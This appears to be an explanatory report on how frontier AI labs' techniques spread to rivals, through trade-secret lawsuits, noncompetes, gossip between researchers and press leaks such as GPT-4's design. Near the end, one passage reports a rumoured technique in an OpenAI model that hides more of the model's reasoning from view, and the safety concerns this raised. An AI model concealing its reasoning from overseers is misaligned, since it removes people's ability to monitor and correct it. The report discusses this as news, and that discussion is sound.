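The order was temporary and did not settle whether Li had stolen anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer accepted at the hearing that Lin would issue an order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. In mid-June 2026 xAI was still pursuing its case against him.

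### xAI's case against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reports that xAI alleged OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" to get proprietary information. xAI said OpenAI had targeted Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to xAI's code, and had used large pay offers to entice them to steal it. OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case. According to its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret, and that the claim rested on the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

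At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would make a plausible case, without examining evidence. Lin's rulings are therefore about what xAI was able to allege, and they don't establish that no secrets reached OpenAI.

Lin considered the eight employees individually in the same court's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which gave tentative views for the lawyers to argue about. Li had never worked at OpenAI. Fraiture had allegedly copied source code to a personal device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before starting there, but xAI had no facts suggesting he used it in the new job. A finance executive had been hostile when xAI asked him to sign a certification on leaving, but Lin thought there could be many reasons for that. Two others had allegedly shared information with an unnamed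 outsider, but it was unclear whether the information was a trade secret or whether they shared it to benefit OpenAI. Another had tried and failed to get into xAI's systems, and xAI alleged nothing specific about the remaining two.

Lin worried that if a future employee's copying were enough to justify a ruling for xAI, a company would risk liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last job.

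On 24 February 2026 Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, in a ruling quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). Li and Fraiture had both been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they allegedly copied the code, but Lin thought this was not enough to plausibly infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. Lin added that xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees.

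xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get evidence of encouragement until discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. This is a real difficulty for any lab in xAI's position, since the messages and code that would support its case are inside the rival. Lin was unmoved. In March the judge refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to gather more facts, on the ground that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

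xAI's new complaint concentrated on Li's interview presentation. OpenAI had recruited Li because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, xAI alleged, and it typically asked candidates to present the technical side of an earlier project. xAI argued that asking this of Li amounted to asking for its methods. It added that OpenAI's interviewers worked in the same field and should have recognised what they were hearing, especially since the first slide carried the words "confidential material".

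Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin wrote that asking candidates about their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process". A person can describe a project's technical aspects without giving away secrets, and xAI had no facts to show that OpenAI asked for more than that.

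Lin was also unconvinced that the interviewers knew they were hearing secrets. xAI did not file the slides with its complaint or allege that Li had shown them, so it was unclear how much detail he gave. He might have used them as notes and never read out the "confidential" label. Even if the interviewers saw it, they could have taken it to refer to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Companies also mark plenty of material confidential that isn't a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a biotechnology firm allegedly received a report with its competitor's name and "Internal Only" on the cover.

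Lin added that xAI's claim would have failed even if OpenAI had known, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI listened. Lin read "acquiring" a secret under the federal act as requiring active conduct, so passively receiving one does not count.

This is one trial judge's reading, and other courts need not follow it. But if they do, a lab can invite a competitor's engineer to talk about recent work, hear something valuable and face no liability, as long as it didn't ask for secrets and the competitor can't detect any later use of them. The candidate may still be liable. Interviews could also spread techniques more widely than hiring does, since a lab interviews many more people than it hires. According to xAI, Li's knowledge of Grok 4 reached OpenAI even though he never joined the company.

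According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI called the suit baseless and part of a "campaign of harassment" by xAI's founder, Elon Musk, and said it never acquired xAI's secrets. No court has checked that denial against OpenAI's records.

A company takes a bigger legal risk when it asks job candidates more pointed questions. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from candidates. If Apple can support that allegation, it would have evidence of the active conduct that Lin found missing in xAI's case. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction to a company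 that supplies data services to AI developers. The judge barred a competitor from using or disclosing information that it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring one of the company's employees.

### Proving that a rival used a secret

If xAI's case had gone ahead, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used something it took. In most industries, a plaintiff can look for clues in the rival's product. Tishler describes a case in which a software company's products had the same odd bugs as a competitor's, which suggested copied code. In another case, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its source code to a new firm. The new firm demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new firm had also mounted its radar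 in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the allegedly stolen code would need it to be. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

Such clues are scarcer in AI. Every frontier lab releases better models every few months, so a sudden improvement isn't suspicious in itself, and the product often shows no trace of how it was trained. Tishler adds that even the developers don't fully understand how their models work, but that seems less important than the difficulty of getting access to their logs. The logs record which code researchers ran and which experiments they copied, so researchers can know this even if they can't explain how a model's weights produce an answer.

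xAI's early success against Li also made its case against OpenAI harder. Since the restraining order kept Li from starting work, xAI could not claim that OpenAI had benefited from anything he did there. For a lab that mainly wants to keep its methods private, that may still be the better outcome, because it kept the alleged carrier away from the rival's models even if it ruined the claim for damages.

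### Noncompetes and paid leave

To enforce a noncompete agreement, an employer doesn't have to show that anyone took or used a secret, only that the employee joined a competitor too soon. But California voids nearly all such agreements for ordinary employees, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore can't normally use them to stop staff in the state from joining a rival.

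Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a noncompete if they consider it reasonable. Nolan reports that the company holds some of its AI researchers to noncompetes of six to 12 months, during which they stay on their normal salary but do no work. The clauses are meant to make their knowledge out of date before they can use it elsewhere.

How well a waiting period protects a technique depends on how long the technique stays useful. Suppose a technique is brand new when the researcher leaves and is worth the same amount to a rival each month until it becomes obsolete. If it would last 24 months, a 12-month wait removes half of what the rival could have gained. If it would last 12 months or less, the wait removes all of it.

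The delay is more effective because most of what a researcher knows isn't brand new. Suppose the techniques they know range evenly from new ones to ones about to expire. If each technique lasts L months in total, their remaining value is proportional to L² on the day of departure and to (L − D)² after a delay of D months. The delay therefore removes 1 − (1 − D/L)² of that value, or all of it if D is at least L.

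| Useful life of a technique | New technique, 6-month delay | New technique, 12-month delay | Mixed ages, 6-month delay | Mixed ages, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 24 months | 25% | 50% | 44% | 75% |

If techniques last only six months, the lab gains nothing from the second half of a year's leave. The extra months are worth paying for when techniques last a year or more. The leave would protect the lab less if a technique's value faded gradually and never quite reached zero. For example, a 12-month delay would remove 75% of a new technique's value if that value halved every six months, but only 29% if it halved every 24 months.

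If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for the same result every eight months, year-old methods need about 2.8 times as much as current ones. A researcher who joins a rival after 12 months of leave would know methods that are well out of date, though some of the rival's progress in that year would have come from published work.

The paid leave seems to cost little compared with the value of the secrets it protects. Some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, so a year's leave at that rate would cost about a tenth of the $100 million at which Amodei valued a single secret. This leaves out the people who turn down a job because of the noncompete, and a lab might lose more from those refusals than it gains from the delay. A noncompete also does little to stop a rival from benefiting from a researcher's judgement and contacts, which lose little value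 in a year, and a researcher on leave can still meet friends from other labs for dinner.

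## How much do researchers at rival labs tell one another?

Researchers can pass on techniques without changing jobs, because many people at competing labs talk to one another, having studied, worked or even lived together. First-hand accounts suggest that gossip is common and that real secrets sometimes get out, but no one appears to have measured how much information they share. A study of American steel mills in the 1980s helps to explain why employees would help a competitor. Its logic implies that researchers who act in their employer's interest will talk freely about small tricks and keep quiet about big ones.

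### A small profession

Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), "Everyone kind of knows who they are." OpenAI alone had about 500 people in research at the time, so the insiders were probably counting only the more experienced ones, and more people than that know something worth repeating.

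The researchers Meta tried to hire in 2025 were mostly in their twenties and thirties, had doctorates from a few elite universities and all knew each other, according to Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025). Researchers from rival labs had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough. Alexei Efros, a professor at Berkeley, had recent doctoral students at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Peebles and Tim Brooks, both former doctoral students at Berkeley, led the team behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Brooks then left for DeepMind while Peebles stayed.

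Most of these people live in or near San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, or in London. They meet at conferences and also at parties, where people talk too freely, according to Aschenbrenner. Dow Jones reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work on restricted floors, often with the blinds drawn, and Safe Superintelligence has asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. These precautions keep visitors from photographing a whiteboard, but they don't prevent researchers from talking to friends outside work.

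A lot of the talk is about jobs. Researchers considering Meta's offers talked about who else was going and whether Meta could win the AI race. The second question is hard to discuss for long without also discussing whose research is going well.

Many of them also come from a culture of openness. Until recently, plenty of the researchers now at AI labs would have been happy to become professors, who make their names by sharing what they find. Chen previously worked in high-frequency trading, where people's first instinct was to keep a discovery from as many others as possible, including colleagues. He found that culture hard to live with. AI labs now have secrets like those of trading firms, but most of their staff chose a different kind of work.

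### What the labs seem to know of one another

Several people in or close to the field think the labs have few techniques to themselves. In *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, from the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, predicts that no company will have exclusive access to any technology, mainly because researchers change jobs so often. He expects money and hardware to set the labs apart instead. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, agrees that ideas flow fairly freely, and sees human effort and each organisation's culture as the bottleneck.

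Former OpenAI staff have made similar remarks. Jerry Tworek, who left in January 2026, says all the major labs are optimising the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differ, according to The Decoder. Bob McGrew, a former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months.

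None of this shows that the techniques spread through conversation. Labs that recruit from the same doctoral programmes and read the same papers would build similar models even if their staff never met. Raschka attributes the spread to people changing jobs rather than to conversation. DeepSeek is in China, so it is hard to attribute its quick development of reasoning models to gossip in San Francisco's group houses.

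The labs also still seem able to surprise people. Lambert recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a minor update, its scores on long documents had jumped from about 30% to 70%, and many people wondered whether the company had found a new algorithm. Lambert, who follows the field for a living, didn't know. But he doesn't work at a frontier lab, and someone at Google or Anthropic may have known more.

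### Shlegeris's crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of the few people to have put a number on what outsiders miss. His 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares having all the private information that a frontier lab employee normally gets with knowing now everything Shlegeris would otherwise know *n* months from now. He asks how large *n* would have to be for the two to be equally useful to him.

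Shlegeris's answer is 2.5 months, though he is not very sure of the figure. The median view among the lab employees he asked was similar, but he asked them informally and says he would like someone to do a proper survey. The figure measures how much the information would help him make AI go well. A rival lab that wanted to train a better model would value the same information quite differently.

The difference is plain from how he breaks the estimate down:

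- Safety work matters most to him. Employees know much more about how their lab trains a model to behave well, what goes wrong and how the lab fixes it. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees also have a better idea of which colleagues would make good decisions under pressure.
- Knowledge of what new models can do comes second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so its staff had a long head start. Labs now release models much sooner after finishing them, and Shlegeris thinks this advantage has mostly gone.
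- Algorithms and architecture come last. He doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less computing power and worse data. Even a big secret about architecture might tell him nothing about safety.

A competitor would probably reverse this order. Shlegeris can most easily do without settings, architectures and the details of reinforcement learning, but these are a large part of what a rival's engineers would want. So his figure of 2.5 months is a poor guide to how far one lab's methods lag behind another's.

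Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time and follows the rumours, so the 2.5 months is what remains after he has heard the gossip. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much people talk, either. Measuring what the gossip adds would require asking the same question of someone equally expert who had no friends at the labs, then comparing the two answers. Shlegeris expects that his answer would differ from that of many readers for this reason, but he doesn't estimate the difference.

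Shlegeris's remarks about his own conversations are more useful here than the estimate. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer things that "seem like leaks of important proprietary information". He also writes that some labs are fairly good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears great gossip about one lab from friends at another. If lab staff tell these things to someone who runs an outside organisation, they probably sometimes tell staff at rival labs too. But Shlegeris doesn't work for a competitor, and his friends may be more careful with people who do.

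One commenter on the post challenged Shlegeris's view of secrets. The commenter had the impression that the labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more information flows between labs than from labs to open-source developers, but couldn't reconcile this with open models being so close behind. The commenter suggested that distillation might explain more of the open models' progress than Shlegeris allowed, that the models might not really be that good, or that the secrets might not matter much. A second commenter argued that open models look closer than they are, partly because their developers have less reason to keep test questions out of the training data, but agreed that the labs have few important secrets and attributed most of their lead to computing power.

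Shlegeris knows of relatively little that was ever common knowledge across the frontier labs without being public, though the first commenter's claim implies that the labs share a pool of such knowledge. Shlegeris's list contains one fairly good candidate, the Chinchilla result on how to divide a computing budget, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. He doesn't explain how they knew. They could have heard about it or run similar experiments themselves.

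Other replies questioned what an insider gains. One pointed out that employees learn more by running their own experiments and questioning the people who ran others than they could by passive reading. Another suggested that people who are sure their lab has the secret to some ability may ignore good outside research on it. A third asked why labs guard character training so closely, and someone answered that labs have already written about it fairly openly, which would weaken Shlegeris's main example.

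Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink while competition forces quick releases. If one lab gets well ahead, for example because AI has sped up its research, it could delay releases, and he thinks the gossip might then stop too.

### Why engineers help their competitors

The most detailed evidence on why people share secrets with rivals comes from American steel "minimills", which melt scrap metal. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, published his findings on them as an article in 1987 and then as a book chapter, *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). From about 40 minimill companies, he chose the four largest and six others at random, and interviewed managers who knew the production process, mostly by telephone. All ten companies regularly traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors.

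An engineer with a difficult problem would call an engineer at another mill whom he had met at a conference. The second engineer would refuse to help if the answer was vital to his own company. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely to be of help one day, he would explain what he knew. Nobody kept track of favors, but people who received help felt strongly obliged to return it. Some mills also trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

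The managers knew about this and approved, as long as it went both ways. "If they don't let us in we won't let them in," Chaparral Steel told von Hippel about plant visits. But staff sometimes shared too much. One mill had found a way to roll a shape no other minimill could make, which earned it an extra $140 a ton for several years. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

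Von Hippel had to rely on what the managers told him about their own trading, and steel is a different business from AI. But he cites a study of 102 firms in Ireland, Spain and Mexico, which traced about 23% of the important information behind their biggest recent innovations to personal contact with apparent competitors. His students' interviews suggested that trading was common in aerospace and rare or absent among makers of powdered metal parts. In some industries, engineers traded more secretively than in steel, and their managers may not have approved. AI labs are presumably more like those industries than like steel, because they have confidentiality agreements and restricted floors.

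### When a trade pays

Von Hippel explains the pattern with a simple model. Two rival firms each know one thing the other doesn't, and the two pieces of know-how are equally valuable. Each piece is worth R to a firm even when its rival has it too, and an extra ΔR when the rival doesn't. If neither firm talks, each has R + ΔR. If they swap, each loses its exclusive advantage but gains a second piece of know-how, and ends up with 2R. Swapping therefore benefits both firms when R is greater than ΔR.

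The table applies this to two invented training techniques. The first is a trick for restarting a training run faster after a chip fails. It is worth $1 million to a lab that has it exclusively, but most of that is saved computing time, which the lab would still save if its rivals had the trick too. The second is a new way to train models that is worth $100 million, the figure Amodei used. Most of its value comes from selling a model that nobody else can match. In each case, the other lab has a technique of equal value to offer.

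| What each lab ends up with | Small trick (R = $0.8m, ΔR = $0.2m) | Major technique (R = $20m, ΔR = $80m) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talks | $1.0m | $100m |
| Both talk | $1.6m | $40m |
| Only one talks: the talker | $0.8m | $20m |
| Only one talks: the listener | $1.8m | $120m |

With the small trick, both labs gain $0.6 million from a swap. Each would gain more by listening and giving nothing back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither does. People return favours because they will need help again, and those who never do so stop getting any. With the major technique, a swap costs each lab $60 million, so the labs have no shared gain to protect by returning favours, and both should stay silent.

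Two labs can gain from trading techniques even when each technique is worth a lot. Suppose each lab has one worth $100 million, with $60 million of that coming from using it and $40 million from having it exclusively. After a swap, each lab would have two techniques worth $60 million each, or $120 million in total. Whether a swap benefits both labs depends on how much value a technique loses when the rival has it too. That loss is smaller the sooner the rival would have found the technique anyway, and if that would have taken only weeks, exclusivity is worth little.

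In interviews, aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely exchanged most know-how, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed once someone had won it. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), an earlier version of von Hippel's study, describes geologists at rival oil companies doing the same before auctions of drilling rights. A competitor could have worked out the same information eventually, but not before the bids were due. AI labs release a new model every few months, so for much of the year they are in the position of an aerospace firm just before a bid.

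A lab that is clearly ahead has another reason to keep quiet. Suppose it has 12 unpublished techniques and its rival has four. If they swap four for four, they have 16 and eight, so the leader goes from having three times as many techniques as its rival to having twice as many. Von Hippel found signs of this elsewhere. Large, innovative companies such as IBM seemed to suppress trading by their employees, while smaller competitors were more relaxed about it. The model therefore predicts more talk between labs that are roughly level than between a leader and the rest.

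A researcher talking over dinner has different incentives from the lab. Someone who owns a hundred-thousandth of the company would lose about $800 if a leak cut the value of the major technique from $100 million to $20 million. In return they might get a useful hint, a peer's respect or a better chance of a job at the other lab. Reputation probably deters leaks more than shares do, since, as von Hippel notes, nobody wants to hire someone prone to betrayal. But a researcher can impress someone with a secret without becoming known for leaking, and people misjudge how much they can share before that happens. This may be why Shlegeris sometimes hears things from friends that their employers would certainly want kept quiet.

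The model also helps explain why gossip about third parties is so common. A researcher at lab A who tells a friend at lab B what lab C is doing gives away none of A's techniques. At most, A loses the advantage of knowing something about C that B didn't. Von Hippel suggested that firms might profit from quickly passing on know-how received from others, because a listener cares only whether it is new. A secret could therefore spread through several labs after one person at the first lab revealed it.

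### What a conversation can carry

The most valuable thing a person can say in a few words is that an approach works. Every one to two months, Chen and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 research projects to decide which ones get computing power. Identifying one of those projects takes a little over eight bits, about the size of one typed letter, if the listener already knows the candidates. A competitor with a similar list would learn a great deal from hearing which project had just moved to the top. Chen also says that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploration than for training the models it releases, so a hint about where to look bears on the larger share of computing use.

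Negative results are just as easy to describe. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A researcher could have shared that in one sentence, and a rival lab could have redirected a large budget if it believed the claim.

Listeners also have to believe what they hear, and gossip is often wrong. A steel engineer could test advice by trying it straight away, but a researcher who hears that a method works may need weeks of experiments to check, and a small test can mislead. The speaker may be repeating a rumour or be excited about an idea that never works. The commenter who thought labs keep many secrets also noted that people inside a lab can work on a direction for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Even well-connected people misjudge the competition.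 Most of them, including staff at American labs, didn't expect DeepSeek's V3 model to be as good as it was, and OpenAI reportedly overestimated what its rivals knew before it released o1, its first reasoning model.

The details are much harder to pass on in conversation. Chen says that "so much is in the practice" of making small improvements when building a big model, such as speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips and keeping the arithmetic accurate. Without that engineering, a lab can't use the number of chips that frontier training now requires. A friend might recall one or two important settings over a drink, but not thousands of lines of such code. The mix of training data is harder still to pass on, and even developers who release their weights and describe much of their training tend to keep it secret.

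McGrew says that when OpenAI was training o1, its researchers already knew they wanted the model to use tools, such as web search, in the middle of its reasoning. He calls the idea "pretty obvious" but hard to implement, and it took another six months to finish and release. So a rival who heard about the plan at a party would have learned almost nothing useful.

When a hint was not enough, steelmakers sent people to another company's plant or trained its workers. A frontier lab can't openly lend an engineer to a competitor to fix its training code, so a competitor that needs more than a hint has to do the work itself or hire someone who has already done it.

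## What do press leaks, rumours and staff hints give away?

A leak in the press or on social media reaches every competitor at once, while gossip between friends reaches one lab at a time. Public leaks about training methods have mostly revealed what a lab was doing and roughly on what scale, but few of the details a rival would need to copy it. The best-known case is the design of OpenAI's GPT-4, which apparently leaked within four months of the model's release in March 2023. People who follow the field disagree about how much such leaks help competitors. It seems to depend on whether a competitor doubted that a method could work or couldn't get it to work.

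### Kinds of leak

Lab employees sometimes describe a method to a reporter, usually anonymously. The reporter can confirm that the source works at the lab and look for a second source, but can seldom test a technical claim. Specialist newsletters such as SemiAnalysis, which covers chips and AI for paying subscribers, can check more because they collect details from many people and compare them with public facts about chip speeds and prices. Their readers include engineers who would notice a mistake, but the newsletters also need a steady supply of secrets to keep selling subscriptions.

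Hints from staff on social media are short and usually vague enough to deny. People who give talks and interviews speak under their own names, which discourages them from making things up, but their interesting remarks are often asides with no detail. Labs may also control when a talk becomes public. Noam Brown of OpenAI spoke about search and planning at the University of Washington in May 2024, but the video appeared only in September, after OpenAI had released o1. Most other talks in the series went online within days, so outsiders suspected an embargo.

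When a company publishes something by accident, there is little doubt that the material is genuine. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original source code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that an intern at another company posted more than 512,000 lines of it, and that people had copied the package over 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this was the second such leak in just over a year, and that it exposed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. Some people wondered whether an insider was leaking material on purpose, since Anthropic had accidentally exposed other material days before, but *The Claude Code Source Leak*, written by a developer, considers that unlikely.

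The leak was enormous, but it covered the program customers use to access the model. Rivals could learn a lot from it about building a coding assistant, but probably little about how Anthropic trains Claude. The much shorter GPT-4 leak would have been more useful to a team planning a training run.

### How GPT-4's design came out

OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, structure or training data. On 19 June 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing, hinted that it consisted of several smaller models, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The next day George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said so outright in *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an interview on the Latent Space podcast, calling GPT-4 "an eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters in each part. The hosts warned their audience that this was "mostly rumor".

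Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the PyTorch software project at Meta, replied on Twitter that he might have heard the same. He guessed that people in the field passed such information around, though "no one wants to say it out loud". At least one well-connected employee of Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had apparently heard about the design before it became public. Hotz's remark therefore probably contained nothing new for some rivals, and it was more useful to developers without such connections.

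On 10 July, SemiAnalysis published a much fuller description in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered it "from many sources". They put most of it behind a paywall, but within a day someone had posted the details on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

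Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave some support in March 2024 when he told the company's annual conference that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). The presentation referred to a "GPT-MoE" (MoE is short for mixture of experts), which many viewers took to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) notes.

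| | Hotz, June 2023 | Patel and Wong, July 2023 | Huang, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts | Mixture of experts |
| Total parameters | 1.76 trillion | About 1.8 trillion | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 8 of 220 billion | 16 of about 111 billion | – |
| Experts used at a time | – | 2 | – |
| Training data | – | About 13 trillion tokens | "Several trillion" tokens |
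| Training cost | – | About $63 million | – |

The first two versions agree on GPT-4's total number of parameters but not on the number and size of its experts. A garbled retelling could explain the difference. Two experts of 111 billion parameters have 222 billion between them, so someone who heard that GPT-4 used about 220 billion parameters at a time, out of 1.76 trillion, could easily have concluded that it had eight experts of 220 billion each. If so, both versions come from the same information, and their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks.

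Huang was well placed to know, because OpenAI ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's chips, though he could have been repeating a figure that had been in the news for months. The mixture-of-experts design and the total size are therefore fairly well supported. The number of experts and the training cost depend much more on one newsletter's unnamed sources.

Outsiders could have worked out part of the design without any leak. To produce each token, chips have to read every parameter the model uses from memory. Patel and Wong estimate that a service needs about 33 tokens a second to keep up with the fastest readers. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so at that speed a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would require reading about 67 terabytes a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older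 chips, for only $0.06 per thousand tokens. Anyone who believed that the model had over a trillion parameters could infer that it used only some of them for each token.

### What a rival could have built from it

The leak contained enough detail to estimate a training budget. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so 222 billion parameters in use and 13 trillion tokens require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have needed eight times as many and, at the same price per operation, would have cost about $500 million instead of $63 million. A rival planning a dense model of that size would have had a strong reason to reconsider.

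Hotz's version could have badly misled the same rival. He said that OpenAI had trained "the same model eight times", and that anyone could spend eight times the money. A lab that took this literally would have done the extra computation that the design is meant to avoid.

Even the fuller version left out most of the work behind the model. It gave the number of experts but not the code that routes text to them, or the settings that keep a few experts from processing nearly all the text while the rest learn little. It named two large public collections of web text but only speculated about the other sources of data. It described how OpenAI spread the model over 128 chips to serve customers, which would have given an engineering team a useful target, but the team would still have needed several months to build such a system. It included little about post-training beyond the fact that some fine-tuning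 data came from the supplier Scale AI and from OpenAI itself.

Patel and Wong thought OpenAI kept the design secret because it was "replicable", and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 soon. The basic idea was about 30 years old, and Google had already published the Switch Transformer, a large language model built on it. According to *Got You*, an anonymous history of AI and therefore a weak source, companies still needed several months after the leak to train and serve such models at scale, and the French company Mistral was the first to do so, in December 2023. Mistral's model was far smaller than GPT-4. The company had also hired from Meta and other labs, so it did not have to depend on a rumour.

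Meta was slower to adopt mixture-of-experts. Its largest Llama models were still dense in 2024, and it switched only with Llama 4 in 2025, almost two years after Chintala's tweet. Chintala may never have discussed GPT-4 with the Llama team, or the team may have known about GPT-4's design but preferred one that was easier to train.

### Two later rumours

In April 2025 a rumour spread that the Chinese company DeepSeek was about to release R2, the successor to its reasoning model R1. The technology site BGR repeated claims that R2 had 1.2 trillion parameters, with 78 billion in use at a time, cost 97% less, and was trained on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. These claims match a Chinese post of 25 April, which a forum user called brucethemoose shared in translation. The post's pseudonymous author claimed to be a "veteran crypto investor", put the saving at 97.3% and promised an "imminent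 release".

DeepSeek's next-generation model, V4, arrived 364 days later, and its larger version had 1.6 trillion parameters (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). The post was wrong about the timing. Its other figures might describe a model that DeepSeek abandoned, but they could equally be made up. The mixture-of-experts design was a safe guess, because DeepSeek's earlier models had one. Readers already had reason to be wary of such rumours. The month before the post, the Chinese outlet Sina cited a source who said R2 would come out on 17 March, which DeepSeek called "false news" (Li, 2025, *DeepSeek Dimisses R2 Rollout Next Week*).

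A September 2026 press report about OpenAI's Astra model had better sourcing. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published before the model's release, described a new technique that improved performance but made the model reveal less of its thinking. With this technique, called "recurrent depth", a model runs its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces the next token, so it can do more work without writing anything down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

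*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours, even after people could use the model. But it explained the idea at length from published research on "looped transformers". A rival that believed the rumours could have started from the same papers. Techniques that worry safety researchers may also leak more readily than others, because an insider can see telling a reporter as a warning to the public rather than a betrayal.

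### Does it help to know that a rival has succeeded?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in late 2023 that hearing about a rival's secret method usually doesn't enable other labs to reproduce it. Branwen was responding to press reports about Q*, a secret OpenAI project on reasoning. Some people expected other labs to catch up soon if the method was just a simple application of reinforcement learning to language models. Branwen replied that a simple method can be very hard to find. Researchers had been trying to combine the two for years and already knew that some version had to work. They lacked the particular version that kept improving when the others broke down or stalled, and hearing that OpenAI had found it wouldn't tell them what it was.

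Branwen added that neural networks often work fairly well even when something is wrong with the method, so a team can spend a long time on a faulty version without realising it. Once the right version is public, people find a dozen earlier papers that make it look obvious. On this view, rivals catch up faster when a lab gives away more. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper contained enough detail for others to copy the model quickly, while its GPT-4 report contained almost none.

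The counterargument is that news of a rival's success can lead a lab to put more money and computing power into the same project, and to persist when it fails at first. Researchers who don't know whether a method can work may give up after three bad results, but if they know that OpenAI has done it, they will look for a mistake in their own work.

Both arguments can be right about different techniques. A lab's chance of success with a technique is the chance that it can work at all, multiplied by the chance that the lab can get it working if it can. A rumour that a rival has succeeded directly raises only the first chance.

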